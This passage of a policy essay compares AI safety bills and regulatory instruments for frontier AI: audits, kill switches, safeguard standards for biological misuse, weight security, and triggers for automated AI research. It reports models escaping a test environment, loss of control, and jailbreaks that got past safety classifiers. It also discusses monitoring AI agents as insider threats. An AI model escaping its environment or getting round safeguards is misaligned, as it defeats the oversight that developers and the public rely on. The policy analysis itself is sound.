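| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | More than $500 million revenue | Publish a framework, undergo audits | Licensed private auditors | Up to $1 million a day | Management and disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced in July) | More than 10^26 operations, with further tiers by spending and revenue | Disclosure for all, frameworks and audits for large developers, continuous assessment for the largest | Private auditors and a new Commerce official | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders | Management, with temporary bans on single models |
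| Senate draft (reported in September) | Most advanced models | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Undecided | Government can block release | General duty, with a power to block release |
| SAFE AI Act (outline, November) | Frontier models | Frameworks, incident reports, transparency | Government and outside reviewers | Civil penalties; emergency authority | Management, with a power to stop a model |

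None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after the House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared a House committee that summer had reached a vote of the full House.

The federal bills could also limit which instruments states may use. The June draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would block new state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting where they concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. The SAFE AI Act would set a minimum and let states go further.

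### An "acceptable" risk without a number

Of the American texts, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to setting a standard for results. Verifiers would judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In Montgomery and colleagues' terms, this is a requirement stated in words, with no criterion or test. Each verifier would propose its own metrics and methods when it applied for a licence.

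Suppose a model would bring $5 billion of benefits but might cause an epidemic costing $1 trillion. If the chance of an epidemic is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion, less than the benefits, and the model passes. At one in 100, the expected harm is $10 billion and it fails. Two competent verifiers could easily differ tenfold in their estimates of that chance.

The definition also compares total benefits with total risk, but safety decisions are usually about whether one more precaution is worth its cost. In the first case, a filter costing $50 million might halve the chance of an epidemic and so prevent $500 million of expected harm. A developer could leave the filter out and still meet the definition. The more useful a model is, the more danger this test allows, even when reducing it would cost little. The bill's minimum requirements for frameworks could close this gap, but officials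 would have to write them first.

The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to fall short, unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This partly addresses the worry that auditors will be lenient when developers choose and pay them, but for the rarest harms, nobody may learn that an approval was wrong until it is too late to prevent the harm.

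### The return of the off switch

In its comparison, which runs to June 2026, CSIS found that none of the newer state bills contained SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and concluded that the requirement had lost support. Within weeks, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, and House lawmakers revived the idea in the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). The requirement on developers is a design mandate that names a function and leaves the technique open.

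Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying the order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

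Such an order temporarily bans one model. It appeals to legislatures because they don't have to agree on a pass mark in advance, but the official still needs evidence about the particular model. The requirement that harm be "imminent" is difficult to meet for the harms that are hardest to measure. For example, if trials conflict on whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the Secretary could struggle to show that a catastrophe is present or impending. The Senate's proposed power to block a release might avoid this problem, depending on the grounds that the final text requires.

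Newsom has changed his position too. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the shutdown power in the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on the governor's announcement, reports that the state would set baseline standards for developers, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown.

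The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would be closer to a ban than anything else in the American state texts, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI has described it as a ban. It would be difficult to write, because there is no agreed measure of how much of a new model is another model's work. If the rule applied only when no human took part, a developer could easily avoid it by having an engineer approve each step.

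Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would probably block the independent testing in this plan. It is less clear whether the act would also block the shutdown power and the cap.

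### Why legislatures choose plans over taxes and limits

Part of the explanation is that legislatures lack the knowledge a performance standard or design mandate requires. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies by letting companies design their own risk management and giving the government the means to check their claims. That is a reasonable aim for a first law, but it doesn't explain why legislators removed provisions they had already written.

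For ordinary pollution, economists tended to recommend taxes, yet governments mostly imposed direct limits. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered a political explanation in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975), arguing that firms prefer limits because a limit on output can work like a cartel.

Suppose ten identical firms each sell 10 units at $10, at a total cost of $100 per firm, so none makes a profit. The government orders each firm to cut its output to 8 units. With less on sale, the price rises to $12, so each firm takes in $96. If producing 8 units costs $82, each firm now makes a $14 profit. To get the same cut with a tax, the government might need to charge $4 a unit. Each firm would then pay $32 in tax and lose $18, until some closed.

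The limit makes money for the firms only if newcomers can't enter the market, and the firms have a strong interest in lobbying for it. Many people would gain from the tax revenue, but each would gain little, so they hardly lobby at all.

None of the AI texts relies on a tax, which fits the theory. But a tax on dangerous AI would also be very hard to design, so its absence is weak evidence for a political cause. The rest of the theory fits less well. A duty to publish a framework doesn't reduce anybody's output, and the strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act fall on the richest developers, not on newcomers. The cartel argument would apply much better to a licence that cost every developer the same amount, or to a freeze on training new models.

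In *Market Competition and Political Influence* (2022), Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya model how firms use market power to gain political influence, which wins them favourable policy and so more market power. This process has a limit because a firm that becomes too dominant no longer wants the same things as the policymaker, but that conflict can make the market work even worse. The model isn't specifically about AI, and frontier AI has several strong competitors rather than one dominant firm. It is most useful as a warning about rules that decide who may compete, because those rules give leading developers the most to lobby for.

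CSIS finds that the most demanding state AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. Leading developers had written safety frameworks before any state required them, so a law that makes them publish and follow one adds little burden. They had much more reason to fight California's SB 1047, which could have blocked them from releasing a model.

The developers have since changed their positions. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Anthropic has proposed its own bill, which would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*). One national rule could suit such companies better than a different one in each state. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint called for "reverse federalism",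 in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This motive is compatible with sincere support for audits, but it suggests that a developer's support may depend on whether audits come with an end to state rules.

Safety groups also mostly accept management rules, but argue about who may add to them and who checks compliance. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft the best federal framework yet but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall. The policy director of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits, praised the FRONTIER Act for its narrower override of state laws and its strong auditing provisions (Capitol Releases).

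Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the checking at first, because no market of independent private assessors exists yet. This seems right for the first few years. It would also take money. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

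The White House has also been an obstacle to strict rules. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. After the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, the White House considered having the government review the most capable models before release, but the order President Trump signed in June made such reviews voluntary.

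### Compliance so far

It is too early to say whether these laws make models safer, but the first dispute over SB 53 showed a problem with enforcing rules that companies write themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act by itself for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Under such a law, the company's own wording determines what counts as a violation. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having officials set minimum requirements within 180 days. California's plan for state standards would also reduce it.

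California's incident reporting may also miss some of the events that have alarmed people most. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that escapes a test and breaks into another company's computers might therefore not count, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes any loss of control, which seems better. Singer and colleagues likewise want California to make sure the government is told enough about serious incidents.

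In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code of Practice, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is better evidence that a company is willing to comply than that it does comply, and the Commission has had the power to issue fines for only four months.

China has the longest record. Its Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, and that summer it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign. These figures show that a state can enforce prior approval on a large scale when it controls which services reach the public. But registration doesn't establish that a model is less dangerous, because the approval test mostly measures something other than danger.

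Better American evidence should be available from January 2027, when California's emergency office must start publishing a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents that developers report.

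## Which instrument fits which risk?

The laws now in force mostly require a developer to address every catastrophic risk in one safety framework. This is convenient, but the facts that determine which instrument fits differ widely between risks. For each risk, a legislature has to ask how well anyone can measure the result, how much officials know about precautions, how similar the firms are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the state can enforce the rule.

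### Help with biological weapons

How much AI models help novices seems to depend on whether they are working on a computer or in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on a computer and found that those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

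*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that the research group Active Site ran in a real laboratory. In it, 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have helped a good deal or made success less likely.

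Those models would have passed the novice trial in the opening section, with its limit of five percentage points. But they date from mid-2025, and today's models are far more capable. A government that relied on the result now would be assuming that the gap between knowing and doing is still as wide.

The evidence on safeguards is better, and mostly encouraging. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that filters on questions and answers cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by less than half a percentage point. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four people got past all eight levels. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts took ten minutes to find a way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse that worked on nearly any question, and more than seven hours to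 find one for a model released six months later.

A filter also has to keep working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The company rated its past chemical and biological risk as worse in retrospect, though still no higher than "low". A test on release day would not have revealed this gap, so a law should require continuous checks that the safeguards are running.

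For a model that a company runs on its own servers, this evidence favours a performance standard for safeguards over a ban on the capability. Testers can measure how long a skilled attacker takes to get forbidden help more reliably than they can measure how much that help benefits a novice. Developers know of several useful precautions, and the few frontier companies are similar enough to meet the same standard. They can also withdraw a hosted model, although that would not reverse an epidemic it had already helped cause.

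Suppose (the figures are invented) that such a model is worth $300 million a year to biologists. Without safeguards, it would add one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of the $1 trillion epidemic, or $1 billion of expected harm. Safeguards stop nine in ten of the people who would otherwise succeed, but they also block some of the biologists' questions, which costs the biologists $30 million. That leaves $270 million of benefit and $100 million of expected harm. A ban leaves neither, so the safeguard standard is better by $170 million. If the added chance without safeguards were one in 100, the remaining harm would be $1 billion and the ban would be better. The two policies are equally good when that chance is about one in 370.

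The answer is different for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. On the same figures, publishing the weights would bring $300 million of benefit and $1 billion of harm. A government could therefore sensibly let a company sell access to a model but forbid it to publish the weights. That ban would still need a capability test, with all the faults such tests have, but it would apply only to a step that nobody can reverse.

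One argument for banning the capability even in hosted models is that safeguards tend to fail all at once. If somebody posts online a method that works on nearly any question, safeguards that stopped nine in ten attackers may stop none the next day, and a thief who takes the weights escapes the safeguards altogether. A model that never learned the dangerous material avoids both problems. A laboratory trial in which current models made novices several times more likely to succeed would be a strong reason to accept this argument. The case for a ban would be weaker if foreign open-weight models could already give the same help, because a ban on American hosted models would then deprive biologists of a good tool and do little to hinder terrorists.

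### Theft of model weights

A design mandate is the best choice against theft because experts largely agree on the basic security controls and inspectors can check them, whereas nobody can reliably measure the resulting protection.

The best argument for choosing management-based regulation instead is that every company's network is different and attackers improve, but a list of required controls that the regulator can revise answers most of this objection. If open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones, the more expensive controls would no longer be worth requiring, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model when anyone could download a comparable one.

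### AI that automates AI research

The third danger is that AI takes over the work of improving AI and then advances too quickly for those responsible to understand and control it. This can happen without a developer releasing anything, because its own staff can use unreleased models to speed up their research. Neither requiring a licence to release a model nor filtering the public version would prevent it.

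The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave a small team from METR, an independent testing group, about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026 and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

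The public part of this evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) points out that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and that including all developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR relied more on other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate.

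METR also examined Anthropic's public risk report from August and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version, which also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

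To meet that threshold, Anthropic has to observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would once have made in two, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports came out, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size of the expected speed-up.

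Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about itself in October, when it published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) says that the company found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in the organisation. Yet in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two companies may be in different positions, but they used different indexes, which outsiders can't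 put on one scale.

### Could a standard rest on these measures?

If a law forbade developers to progress at more than twice their previous rate, Anthropic would comply according to three figures from one assessment (1.1, 1.4 and 1.9) and break the law according to a fourth (2.9). The result also depends on the starting period, because a slow stretch before late 2025 would make the later speed-up look larger than it was. A developer facing such a limit would have a strong incentive to prefer an analysis under which it complied.

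The index is also unsuitable as an early warning, because it moves only after the research has succeeded. Some of the tests behind it are close to their maximum scores. Looking only at released models would be worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump in April and no lasting change of pace, and that only Anthropic's unreleased models ruled this out.

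Surveying staff doesn't reliably show how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had objected to an earlier Anthropic report that relied on a staff survey, citing the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

A twelvefold gain for staff may still be compatible with a doubling of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a model's ability depends on both training compute and methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that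 figure, or about four to nine times. Since new ideas get harder to find, Cotra puts the present speed-up at perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. If this is roughly right, the way people do research can change enormously before overall progress doubles in speed.

These measures are therefore too weak for a performance standard, but a regulator can use them to decide when to look more closely, and few companies need watching. Some precautions are also clear enough to require. Under its policy, as Zinner describes it, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats from insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

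The best fit for now is management-based regulation that covers internal use, with a design mandate for keeping those records and for the ability to stop AI agents quickly. An outside assessor should have a legal right of access. METR had access only because Anthropic agreed, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An assessor could report to the regulator in full even where publishing the details would help rivals.

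Cotra's argument is also the best case for a hard limit on automated research. If each model speeds up work on the next one, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A yearly management review would be nearly useless at that speed. This extrapolation is fragile because experiments still take time and computing power. But if the next assessment found that the pace had risen again, say from two to four times the old rate, a system of plans and audits would be hard to defend. Evidence that the speed-up had faded would favour keeping that system without adding stricter rules.

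### Permits with a price above and below

A government can also combine instruments for a single risk. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence developed the classic combination in *Effluent Charges and Licenses Under Uncertainty* (1976). The regulator issues a fixed number of tradable pollution permits, charges firms for any pollution beyond their permits, and pays them a smaller amount for each unused permit.

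Suppose a regulator issues permits for 100 tonnes of pollution. At that level, removing one more tonne will cost either $800 or $200, and the regulator doesn't know which. The cost rises by $10 with each further tonne removed. Firms pay $700 for each tonne they emit without a permit and receive $300 for each unused permit. If removal turns out to be expensive, firms emit 10 tonnes more than the permits allow and pay the charge, because removing those tonnes would cost more than $700 each. If it turns out to be cheap, they remove 10 tonnes more than they have to, stopping when the cost of removing another reaches $300.

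| Cost of removal | Permits alone | $500 charge alone | Permits with charge and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 tonnes | 130 tonnes | 110 tonnes |
| Low | 100 tonnes | 70 tonnes | 90 tonnes |

If one more tonne does $500 of harm at the 100-tonne level, and each further tonne does $20 more harm than the one before, then 110 and 90 tonnes are exactly the right amounts. In general, the best combination is at least as good as permits alone or a simple tax, because both are special cases of the combination. Permits alone have a prohibitive charge and no payment, and a simple tax has a charge equal to the payment.

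A permit scheme that lets firms exceed the limit for a fee would be a poor fit for preventing AI from helping people make pathogens, because one dangerous model may be enough to cause a disaster. It makes more sense for controlling the overall pace of AI development. A government could issue permits for a total amount of frontier training compute and sell extra permits at a high price, so that a limit set too low would not stop valuable work completely. The government would still have to rely on compute as a proxy for progress and guess the right price, and with only five to ten buyers, one rich developer could buy up the permits to keep rivals out.

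### A trigger from threshold to consequence

A trigger is a more promising way to combine these instruments for AI. The law sets a threshold in advance and specifies the duties that begin when a developer crosses it. Company safety frameworks already work this way, but the companies set the threshold, test whether they have crossed it and decide what follows.

Suppose a statute on automated research sets a baseline period and has an outside assessor estimate a developer's pace of progress from all its models, including unreleased ones. If the assessor's central estimate reaches 1.5 times the baseline rate, the developer has 30 days to start recording everything its AI agents do in research and to give the assessor the records. If the top of the assessor's range reaches twice the baseline rate, the developer also may not start a training run larger than its last one until the regulator has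 accepted its safety plan.

Based on the published index alone, Anthropic would have triggered both stages in November. The central estimate was 1.9, and the top of the range was 2.8. If the law had used the central estimate for the stricter stage, that stage would not have begun, so the choice between the central estimate and the top of the range can matter more than the threshold. Using the top makes sense if missing a real acceleration would do much more harm than a needless delay. It also gives the developer a reason to hand over good data, because a narrower range is less likely to reach the threshold. But a developer with no speed-up might face a delay just because its scores were noisy.

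The obvious objection is that somebody will move the threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a developer whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic's November declaration is some evidence against this, since the company could have kept saying the figure was below two. But it made the declaration in a securities filing, where misleading investors is illegal, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic had also written the resulting duties for itself, and it says it cannot commit alone to the more demanding steps it recommends for the whole industry.

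Putting the threshold in a statute removes much of the risk that a developer will weaken it to keep up with rivals, because the developer can't rewrite the statute and its rivals face the same one. Legislators could still weaken the threshold under pressure, but they could make that harder by requiring published reasons for any relaxation and applying it only to future models.

Noticing too late is the more difficult problem. Suppose the assessor measures progress over the previous 12 months, and a developer's pace doubles on 1 January. The measured rate reaches 1.5 times the old pace at the end of June and twice the old pace at the end of December. If the assessor needs two months to report, a trigger set at 1.5 times goes off at the end of August. By then the developer has made as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at the old pace. A trigger set at twice the old pace goes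 off six months later, after the equivalent of 28 months of progress. Measuring over three months would be quicker but much noisier, because few models appear in that time.

Forecasters don't reliably predict speed-ups. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic admitted in its filing of 2 November that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

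A legislature can set the trigger early and attach light duties to it, such as keeping records, so that a false alarm does little harm. It can let the trigger depend on expected progress, as Anthropic's does, provided the assessor sees the forecasts. It can also fine a developer that should have known it had crossed the threshold, which gives the company a reason to check. All of these measures require a regulator with staff who can understand the assessor's report. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will probably act too late. They oppose strict rules in the meantime, but a trigger is compatible with most of their advice because its strict duties don't apply until there is some evidence that they are needed.

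### Limits that expire

Winter and Bullock also warn that existing rules are hard to change. An expiry date helps by making the legislature decide again. In the example, the pause on larger training runs could end after 180 days unless the regulator renewed it based on new evidence.

A limit with an expiry date may lapse because politicians can't agree, not because the danger has passed. The American ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it passed, when Congress failed to renew it. A developer that knows the date can also buy chips while it waits, then restart faster than before. If wrongly lifting a limit would do more damage than wrongly extending it, the law should set a deadline for the regulator to review the evidence and keep the limit in force until the review is done. That seems safer for a limit on publishing model weights, because nobody can take them back once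 they are published. A pause on training is easier to reimpose, so it can reasonably end automatically.
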